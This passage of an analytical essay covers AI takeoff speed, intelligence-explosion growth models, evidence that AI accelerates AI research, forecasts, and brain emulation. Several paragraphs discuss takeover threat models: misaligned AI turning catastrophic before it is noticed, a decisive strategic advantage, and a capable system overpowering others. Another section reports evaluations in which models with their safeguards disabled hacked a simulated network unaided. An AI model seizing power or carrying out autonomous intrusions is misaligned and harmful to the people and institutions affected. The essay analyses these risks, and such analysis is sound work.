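A late takeoff could still be smooth if unfinished software were useful, though Sandberg writes that it is hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both. People would use their growing computing power for partial versions, leaving little spare when the last part arrived. Language models have developed roughly this way, with companies making them about as large as they could afford. A large overhang is more likely for a method that uses existing chips far more efficiently, or for one that does nothing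 valuable until it is complete.

Complexity can therefore delay a takeoff and then make it more sudden. If intelligence needs many parts that work only together, finding them all might take 20 years longer than building the computers. At the rate in the example, the budget for one copy would by then pay for 1,024 copies at once. If the parts are useful separately, the same complexity would spread the change over those 20 years. How sudden the takeoff is depends on whether the parts work separately, which we can't learn by counting them.

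### A jump on one task

A recent hacking test shows what crossing a threshold can look like. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes three OpenAI models' attempts to break into a simulated company network without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but its successors GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

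The institute, a government research body, had made this network harder to attack than its earlier ones and had not deliberately left a way in. But the conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them helping with attacks, no security team defended the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. Their success does not show that someone using the public version could break into a well-defended company. Even so, Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by saying organisations must reassess their resilience now.

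On other hacking tests, the same generation of models improved much less abruptly. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on tests of complete attacks rose from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and the rate on hard tasks involving real software and hardware rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Neither model solved any task in the most difficult category. The two success rates roughly doubled, whereas the score on the institute's network went from zero to perfect.

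All-or-nothing scoring accounts for some of the contrast. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported results from an easier network, where a complete attack took 32 steps. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, never finished. Counting only complete attacks, this was a new ability, but the average number of steps completed showed a substantial but ordinary improvement, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview.

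Twelve runs are also too few to measure reliability very precisely. A model that succeeded 80 per cent of the time would still succeed in all 12 about 7 per cent of the time. Every run used the same network, so the result is weak evidence of how often the model would succeed on others.

Overall hacking ability has nevertheless been growing unusually fast. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The first rate multiplies ability by 2.8 in a year, and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, but it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

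The likely cause is broader progress. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that hacking skills are increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and working independently. Steady general improvement can therefore produce sudden success on a particular task. If a hundred tasks have thresholds at different levels of ability, AI will cross them at different times, so its average score will rise smoothly even though its score on each task jumps. General ability would jump only if AI crossed a large share of the thresholds together. This could happen if AI gained something it had lacked that many tasks require, such as reliable memory, but a jump on a single network is not evidence that it has happened.

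### Little warning and few chances to correct mistakes

If general ability did jump, developers would have few chances to learn from systems that resembled the dangerous one. If takeoff instead took five years, with a new model every six months, they could study ten models and correct problems in each. In the most extreme version of Byrnes's scenario, a single training run would go from an unimpressive system to a superintelligent one, leaving no intermediate model to study. Tests of language models might not help much either, because the new AI would learn differently.

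Misalignment that was harmless in a weak system could then become catastrophic before anyone noticed it. Byrnes is also pessimistic about getting the new AI to help make itself safe, because he expects that by the time it could contribute to that research, it could build superintelligence more easily than solve the safety problem.

A sudden jump could also give one actor or system a decisive strategic advantage. If capability doubles every two years, a two-month lead puts the leader only about 6 per cent ahead, but if the doubling time is two months, the leader is twice as capable. Very fast progress can therefore make a short lead important even without a sudden jump. AI Impacts' *Will AI see sudden progress?* suggests that a takeover without such a jump is possible but less likely.

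Christiano hopes that well-aligned AI systems would reduce this danger by using up the opportunities a misaligned one could exploit, for example by repairing insecure computers and competing for the resources it would need. Byrnes doubts that they would have time. Even if weaker AI had spread around the world for five years, he thinks a far more capable system could still outbid or overpower it, and could use each gain to obtain more. The outcome depends on how large the last jump is, because systems would have a good chance of resisting a new rival that was only slightly better than they were.

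Yudkowsky and Soares think AI would be dangerous even if progress were slow, because they expect misaligned AI to be fatal whenever it surpasses humans. For them, the possibility of a threshold mainly affects when people have to act, since waiting until AI is slightly better than humans at everything could leave almost no time. Shulman and Sandberg argue that a late, sharp breakthrough would be especially hard to prepare for. After decades of disappointing results, few institutions would pay for protection against a breakthrough that seemed unlikely, and once it came, the advantage of being first would tempt developers to neglect safety.

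A developer far ahead of its rivals could slow down and use its lead for testing. It would have to keep its method secret, though, as Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of groups would have enough computing power to copy it. Even with secrecy, he expects the delay to last months at best.

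## Would AI that improves AI make progress explode?

Byrnes's sudden takeoff needs only human researchers and one missing idea, whereas in the intelligence explosion that I. J. Good imagined, each AI helps to build a better one. Chalmers showed that progress in such a loop can level off if each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller gain in the next generation. The outcome depends on how much more research better AI can do and how much harder the remaining research gets.

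### The growth equation

A short equation can describe both effects. Let A be AI's level of capability. In the simplest model, the speed at which A grows depends on A itself:

dA/dt = kA^r.

Here dA/dt is the rate of growth, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r is the returns exponent. When A doubles, the rate of growth becomes 2^r times as large. If r is 0, AI capability grows by the same amount every year. If r is 1, growth is exponential, and each doubling takes as long as the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

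The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains where r comes from. He starts with a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, measures how much research loses when people work in parallel, because they duplicate work and have to coordinate. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same labour always brings the same percentage growth in A. If β is 0.25, each doubling of A cuts that growth rate by about 16 per cent.

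In Jones's model, people do the research, so L grows only as fast as the number of researchers. AI changes this. Let A measure AI's efficiency, meaning how much research it does with a given amount of computing power C. Total labour is then computing power times efficiency:

L = C × A.

A company that doubles its AI's efficiency can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting C × A in place of L gives

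dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If computing power stays constant, so does δC^λ, and we can call it k. This is the original equation again, with

r = 1 + λ − β.

Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra labour from better AI more than makes up for the harder problems. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.25, r is 1.35.

### How complexity and range enter the equation

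Complexity affects r through β. Suppose intelligence consists of thousands of independent parts that each take the same work to find. If every part makes AI 1 per cent better, the same labour keeps producing the same percentage growth, and β is 0. If every part instead adds a fixed amount, each one gives a smaller percentage gain as AI improves, and β is 1. In that case r can't be above 1, because λ is at most 1, and progress is never faster than exponential. Researchers also tend to find the easy parts first, which raises β further. Complexity therefore makes an explosion less likely, but the number of parts alone doesn't determine β.

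Real AI will eventually reach a ceiling set by physics, hardware or a particular family of algorithms, although the equation has none. Range is the distance to that ceiling, so it determines how many doublings can happen before AI gets there.

An example shows how the two combine. The doubling time is proportional to A divided by its growth rate, or A^(1−r), so each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. In this example, the first doubling takes a year, and the values of r below are illustrative, not estimates.

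| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.81 times | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years | 20 years |
| 0.7 | 1.23 times | 7.9 years | 273 years |

Five doublings make A 32 times as large, and twenty make it about a million times as large. If the range is so narrow that it has room for only five, r matters fairly little, because the five take only 2.3 times as long in the slowest case as in the fastest. If there is room for twenty, r matters far more, because the last doubling takes a week when r is 1.3 and 52 years when r is 0.7.

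Two forecasters could therefore agree about how hard AI research is but expect very different futures because they disagree about how much room AI has to improve. They could also agree that this room is vast but differ by centuries about when AI will reach the limit.

### Why each round takes time

When r is 1.3, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into 5.3 years. A would pass every finite level before then, and its curve on a graph would approach a vertical line, called an asymptote. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen. He also shows that the equation overstates how easily it could happen, because it treats improvement as continuous when AI improves in rounds. Developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help with its successor.

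Ord calls the length of one round the generation time. Each round adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite after any finite number of rounds, however large the gains. It can reach infinity by a certain date only if infinitely many rounds happen before then, which requires the generation time to shrink towards zero.

It also has to shrink fast enough. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

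2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

But if the rounds took 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total length would grow without limit, so progress would have no vertical asymptote even though the rounds kept getting shorter.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign some of the software tools around it in seconds, but those tools are a small part of what makes it good at research. Improving the main stage of training takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology could take decades.

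A minimum generation time can slow an explosion without stopping it. In the example with r at 1.3, suppose each round brings one doubling and takes at least three months, about the time it now takes to train a leading model. The limit begins to matter at the eighth doubling, and twenty doublings take 7.3 years instead of 5.2, still far less than the 20 years they would take if r were 1.

Ord suggests that an explosion might pass through four phases. At first, people do nearly all the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the work, generation times fall and the growth rate itself rises. Once generation times reach their minimum, growth becomes exponential again, but at a machine's pace. Finally, AI approaches a ceiling and its progress levels off.

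In the second phase, growth would look explosive even though it was not heading towards an asymptote. If capability grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after and so on, it would still be finite at every future date. Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out growth towards an asymptote. He suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times.

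The process could be dangerous even without an asymptote. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, each year would bring as much progress as a decade did before.

### Efficiency is not intelligence

The derivation of r works only because A measures efficiency. If A rises a thousandfold, a company can run a thousand times as many AI researchers on the same chips, but in the equation none of them becomes smarter. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, and would presumably do so when that helped more than improving efficiency.

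It is a lower bound on progress in AI research, but it may be a poor guide to AI's abilities in general. Ord notes that even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might fail at tasks where nobody can score the answers reliably. An efficiency explosion could therefore produce vast numbers of excellent AI programmers that were no better than people at judging a political negotiation.

Some measures can become infinite without anything dramatic happening. Suppose we measure an AI by the average time it works before making a mistake. If it stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, that time becomes infinite, but its success rate has only risen to 100 per cent. Ord gives a similar warning about the "time horizon", a popular measure of the length of tasks that AI can complete. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but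 it might still be uncreative or slow to learn.

### Forethought's estimates

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate how much this loop would speed up AI progress. They imagine that an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which increases its research labour 900-fold. They assume that the company's computing power stays fixed and that it never pauses for safety checks or to let people catch up.

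They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would then happen in less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that more than ten years would. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, when better software and more computing power contributed about equally. Since only software improves in the model, three years of progress in one year requires six years' worth of software progress.

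The percentages come from many simulations, each of which draws four quantities at random from these ranges:

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns ratio | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Factors of ten before the ceiling | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of research speed from doubling labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden compared several estimates of the initial speed-up. In a survey, five AI researchers expected overall progress to become 2 to 20 times as fast. Their typical answer of 5 implies a tenfold speed-up in software alone. A simple economic calculation gave a fifteenfold speed-up.

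The returns ratio is how many times software doubles when total research effort doubles. Davidson and Houlden also call it r, but it differs from Ord's exponent. The ratio divides the effect of extra labour by the rate at which ideas get harder to find, whereas Ord subtracts one from the other. Both numbers pass 1 at the same point, where progress starts to accelerate. The median ratio of 1.2 corresponds to an exponent of only 1.05.

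That median comes from a long chain of adjustments. In computer vision, each doubling of the number of researchers went with 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden doubled this figure because efficiency gains also make models more capable, then raised it to about 4 to include improvements made after the initial training. They lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer collect easy gains at each new scale of hardware. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 to account for returns getting worse by 2030.

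Several of these steps are guesses, and the result is close to the threshold between accelerating and slowing progress. Without the doubling for capability, the same steps give about 0.6, and progress would slow down after the initial speed-up.

How much more efficient training can become is even less certain. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to take over the research will need about 10^28 calculations to train, while a person needs about 10^24 to learn what an adult knows. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times as efficient. They multiply this by another 10^4 to 10^10 for ways to improve on the brain, such as better teaching material and far more of it. They call this a "massive remaining uncertainty".

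At the median values, the simulated explosion speeds up only slightly as it proceeds, with each doubling of software taking at most 4 per cent less time than the last. The returns ratio falls as software approaches the ceiling, dropping below 1 after a sixth of the doublings. Most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump rather than from the feedback loop.

For the same reason, a loop that slows down could still change a great deal. If the returns ratio were 0.6 and stayed there, research that began at eight times the old pace would slow to the old pace only after software had doubled in quality 15 times, making it more than 30,000 times as good.

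Davidson and Houlden think that 30 years of progress in one year would require either enormous efficiency gains or a new kind of AI, such as the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects. Their model assumes that smooth trends continue, so we can't use it to estimate how likely such a discovery is.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that belief in an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions that go far beyond the evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold before 18 months have passed, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad thinks claims like this need extraordinary evidence, and that it isn't enough to show that such growth is possible or that a few considerations point towards it.

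He also warns against extending a curve just because it fitted past data. The world's population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion.

Ord's analysis suggests a partial reply, which is that a model can describe most of a rise correctly and fail only near the top. Over the very long run, population did grow faster as it got larger, until something else limited it. Thorstad's example shows why the ceiling matters, but it doesn't establish how high AI's ceiling is. If that ceiling is many factors of ten above the starting point, a model that wrongly predicts infinite growth could still be right about a millionfold increase.

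Thorstad's strongest evidence concerns β. In the 1950s, drug companies got more than 40 approved drugs from every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but by the 2000s they got less than one. From 1971 to 1991, rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Chip researchers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity about every two years, but their productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

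However, the growth equation already allows for ideas getting harder to find, so an explosion depends on whether labour grows fast enough to compensate. Chips are an encouraging case for believers in an explosion. At one doubling every two years, their capacity doubled about 21 times in that period, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of capacity. If the chips themselves had been doing the research, labour would have grown much faster than the difficulty did. But chip research also takes expensive factories and years of construction, so the loop could still have been slow. Drugs are a better example for Thorstad, since their returns fell far more steeply.

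Thorstad also objects to Bostrom's belief that recalcitrance would fall as AI became more intelligent. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Bostrom took the history of hardware and software to suggest that AI's intelligence doubled every 18 months. Thorstad replies that hardware improved enormously while intelligence rose much more slowly. He asks what it could mean for machine intelligence to have grown by a factor of 33 million in fifty years.

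This complaint is fair for growth rates, which depend on the scale, as they do with chess ratings. The choice of scale has less effect on whether growth has an asymptote. Ord points out that if A becomes infinite by some date, so does its logarithm. But the growth rate matters more for forecasts of the next few years, so the lack of a unit is a real problem for them.

Thorstad disagrees with Davidson and Houlden less than their papers' titles suggest. He argues against the claim that AI will become hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as a person. The speedup Davidson and Houlden consider, three years of progress in one year, would not require that, so it could happen even if Thorstad is right.

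### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

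Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index of model capabilities rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably helped to start it.

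Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. The removed material includes METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up. Epoch AI had earlier found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability. That acceleration began in 2024, around when companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so a new training method can evidently speed up progress too. Epoch AI also cautioned that tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have improved as fast.

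METR's finding does not show whether r is above 1, because research speeds up as AI takes over work from people even if each later doubling takes longer than the last. A twofold speed-up is evidence about the size of the initial jump, which matters a great deal in Davidson and Houlden's model, but much weaker evidence about what would happen once people were no longer doing any of the research.

### Would a shortage of computing power slow the loop?

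AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to run. If a company has 900 times as much labour and the same number of chips, each AI researcher can run only a tiny share of the experiments. The simplest version of the growth equation leaves out this constraint.

Davidson and Houlden deal with it by making research depend equally on labour and computing power, so that the useful input is the square root of their product. A hundred times as much labour then counts as only ten times as much input. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, the exponent r falls from 1.35 to

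1 + 0.6/2 − 0.25 = 1.05.

If the first doubling takes a year, twenty doublings take 14.7 years with the bottleneck instead of 4.6. Even this fairly mild bottleneck removes most of the acceleration.

The bottleneck would be much more severe if labour could not replace computing power at all. The discussion of a post by Thomas Kwa gives an example from programming. Researchers spend half their time writing code and half on other work, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work. If AI made coding instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work, but they would produce at most twice as much code as before. If experiments limited AI research in the same way, adding researchers, even millions of them, would soon stop helping.

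Researchers' own guesses suggest that the limit is not this strict. In interviews for *AI 2027*, some researchers expected to make progress about 40 per cent more slowly with a tenth of the computing power, whereas a strict bottleneck would slow them by 90 per cent. But Davidson and Houlden's scenario involves a much larger cut. Each AI researcher would have a thirtieth of a human researcher's present share and would think 30 times as fast, which leaves only 1/900 of the computing power for the same amount of thinking. At some point there may be too little to test a new idea at a useful scale.

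METR's report offers some evidence that labour can make up for limited computing power. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists as a central conclusion that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much labour would have to increase to double the pace of AI progress. Progress depends on computing power as well as better methods, so methods may have to improve two or three times as fast. If finding better methods depends equally on labour and experiments, labour must rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the necessary increase may be about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the boost to labour at about twelvefold.

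The agreement between the two figures is less reassuring than it looks. Cotra's tenfold figure follows from assuming that labour and computing power can replace each other to a certain extent, so it isn't evidence that they can. Employees often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and leading companies were still adding computing power during the year METR studied. The most explosive software scenarios require AI to speed up research on a fixed supply of chips, and nobody has yet seen how far it can do so. A hardware overhang would ease the limit on computing power by giving AI researchers spare capacity.

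### Current forecasts

METR's report led the AI Futures Project, the prominent forecasting group that wrote *AI 2027*, to change its mind. The group now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this roughly as AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could have only one or the other. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

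Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's figures that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then forecast when the superhuman researcher will arrive. Extending the recent trend in AI's "research taste", its judgement about which research is worth doing, gave a date between July and September 2027. A forecast based on the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates gave late 2027, and one based on employees' reports of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure. Adding an estimate of how much AI was helping in May made the model's date later.

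Several of these results depend on data about a single company, so they support one another less than separate evidence would. The model's record is also mixed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported in August that its forecasts had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of the model then gave less than a 4 per cent chance that AI would speed up progress 1.7-fold by November. The model has so far underestimated the speed-up, and its forecasts for the future may be wrong too.

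*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later revised to 75 per cent. Meanwhile, the group has been moving its forecasts earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a few months.

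Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait based on the same developments. In a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. Kokotajlo's estimate is above 50 per cent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

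Erdil doubts the loop itself. For software alone to cause an explosion, AI would have to keep finding large improvements over many factors of ten, with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed real-world data. He does not think the evidence justifies much confidence that it could. In terms of the growth equation, he questions whether r stays high enough and whether the ceiling is far enough away.

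Kokotajlo relies more on how close AI is to taking over AI research. He thinks this is slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027, and he expects progress to accelerate sharply afterwards. In his view, existing weaknesses, such as AI's need for huge amounts of data, would then disappear fairly quickly because so much more research would go into fixing them. This is plausible for weaknesses that better algorithms can fix, but less convincing where AI lacks information that only the outside world can supply, since additional AI researchers would still have to wait for it.

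METR's evidence bears more directly on Kokotajlo's argument than on Erdil's. It suggests that AI is taking over research quickly, which makes it more likely that the initial speed-up will come early. But it does not show how long the loop could run on fixed resources, so all the numbers in the report are compatible with Erdil's view.

Others who once expected a gradual takeoff have moved closer to Kokotajlo. Paul Christiano argued against sudden jumps on the grounds that weaker AI would transform the economy first. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, while accepting that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning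 abilities.

Erdil and Kokotajlo also made predictions for 2027, so we will see fairly soon whose view is closer to the truth. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam and control a robot that folds laundry at roughly human speed.

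## If intelligence is too complex to design, would brain emulation come first?

Complexity makes a mind harder to design, whether the researchers are people or AI systems, but it does not obviously make an existing mind harder to copy. Someone can copy a book in a language they cannot read, and engineers might record a brain's parts and connections and run them as software without knowing how they produce thought. If intelligence needed 20,000 principles instead of 20, designing it might take a thousand times as much research, while copying a brain would take the same amount of work as before. Greater complexity therefore favors copying over designing, so the first human-level machines could be emulated people.

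The argument has four premises:

- A brain's behaviour follows from parts that engineers can model one at a time.
- Engineers can record enough detail from a real brain.
- Computers can run the resulting model at a useful speed and price.
- No other route to human-level machines is quicker.

### Three tasks

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation reproduces them through the same internal causes, down to a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. If a user asked it about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it would probably make up a memory, whereas an emulation of the diarist would either recall the event or report having no memory of it.

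Building an emulation involves three tasks. First, researchers record the activity of neurons in a living animal, using electrodes or proteins that glow when a neuron fires. Second, they map the wiring of a dead brain by cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. Third, programmers represent each neuron as an equation that turns inputs into outputs. They adjust the numbers in these equations until the model reproduces the recorded activity, then test it on recordings it has not seen or let it control a simulated body.

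The neuron counts below come from the report's web edition, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*. Progress falls off steeply as brains get larger.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map so far | Largest recordings of single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | About 300 | Complete, for about ten animals | About half of all neurons |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80 per cent of the brain |
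| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete, for both sexes | Tens of thousands of neurons |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 0.2 per cent of the brain | About a million neurons |
| Human | About 86 billion | About 0.00007 per cent of the brain | Tiny samples from hospital patients |

### The falling cost of a wiring map

The first complete wiring map, of the roundworm in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron. Recent projects on small animals cost about $100 per neuron. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron for mice, because their neurons are larger and have more branches. At that price, proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $70 billion. Mapping a brain for $1 billion in total would require lowering the cost to roughly $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human.

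In 2023, the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and proofreading another $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons now thinks about five years and $100 million might be enough, though he also puts the first map in the "low hundreds of millions" in the same essay. His estimate is lower mainly because of PATHFINDER, a Google program that reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. That alone would cut Wellcome's proofreading figure to between $90 million and $260 million. Researchers can also now swell brain tissue to twenty times its normal size, which lets them see the connections with ordinary light microscopes.

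A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain. By simple extrapolation, the first map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion, a huge sum, but one that large AI companies or governments could raise. The cost of mapping the brain's wiring is therefore unlikely to rule out emulation.

### Why data is the bottleneck

Nobody has produced a faithful emulation of a roundworm, because researchers lack the data to set the numbers in each neuron's equation. They have had the worm's wiring map for about 40 years, but it shows only which neurons connect, not how each one responds. Computing power is not the obstacle, since a single computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, more than six times as many as the worm has.

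These data are hard to collect even in a worm. The best recordings cover half of its neurons for a few minutes while it is held still, and less than a third while it crawls, because its head moves too fast for the software to follow. In mice, researchers can record a million neurons 20 times a second, which produces 20 million measurements a second. Recording every human neuron 200 times a second would produce 17 trillion, about 860,000 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future. Researchers would have to learn from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then apply those rules to human brains, which nobody has shown to work.

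Computing power achieves little without data, as a 2024 simulation by researchers at Fudan University in China shows. It included all 86 billion neurons of a human brain and used 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run AI. Five minutes of brain activity took ten hours to compute. But the team had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, so the model was as large as a human brain but did not copy any particular person's.

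### Flies that cannot remember

The best test of brain emulation so far comes from fruit flies. In 2024, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, ran a model of the fly's brain with its complete wiring. When the researchers stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, roughly as it does in real flies. Most of the model's neurons were inactive during the test, and the model could not reproduce flight, courtship or learning.

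In March 2026, the company Eon Systems went further by connecting a model of 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). The model cannot form memories, because nothing in it changes the connections between neurons. In September, the research institute HHMI Janelia, Google and their partners presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, illustrated in Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports that the map contains over 166,000 neurons and that programmers soon had it playing the video game *Doom*.

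Such videos are poor evidence of emulation. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code he could find and concluded that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game *Beat Saber* had been trained heavily on one song, made little use of what it saw and could not play other songs. A flexible enough program can produce good behaviour with almost any network attached to it, so the behaviour may depend little on the fly's wiring.

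### How much must engineers understand?

Memory is a problem for the claim that copying a brain requires no understanding of how it works. As a brain runs, its connections strengthen or weaken over minutes and hours, and new ones form over days. To build an emulation that can think for longer than a few minutes, researchers have to know the rules for these changes. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* calls these rules the critical uncertainty. To learn them, researchers would have to watch the same connections for days, but the methods that show connections clearly enough also destroy the tissue.

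Small errors in these rules might matter a great deal. Antidepressants, lack of sleep and even a change in a single gene can alter how people learn or feel, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules could resemble a person on a strong drug. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a discussion guide to Bostrom's book, cites the physicist Richard Jones, who argues that emulation is infeasible because engineers would have to simulate individual molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues treat the necessary level of detail as an open question for experiments.

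The case for copying therefore depends on where the complexity is. If neurons follow fairly simple rules and the complexity lies in how billions of them connect, a scanner can capture those connections without anyone understanding them. If much of the complexity lies inside each neuron, it makes copying harder too. Copying a brain would then be unlike copying a book, because researchers would also need to discover how the scanned neurons change over time.

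The likely dates also count against emulation coming first. If researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons, Schons guesses that a mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. Erdil's median date for full automation by AI is 2040, which is relatively late but still earlier than Schons's optimistic date for human emulation. The first human emulation would probably also combine data from many brains rather than reproduce one person.

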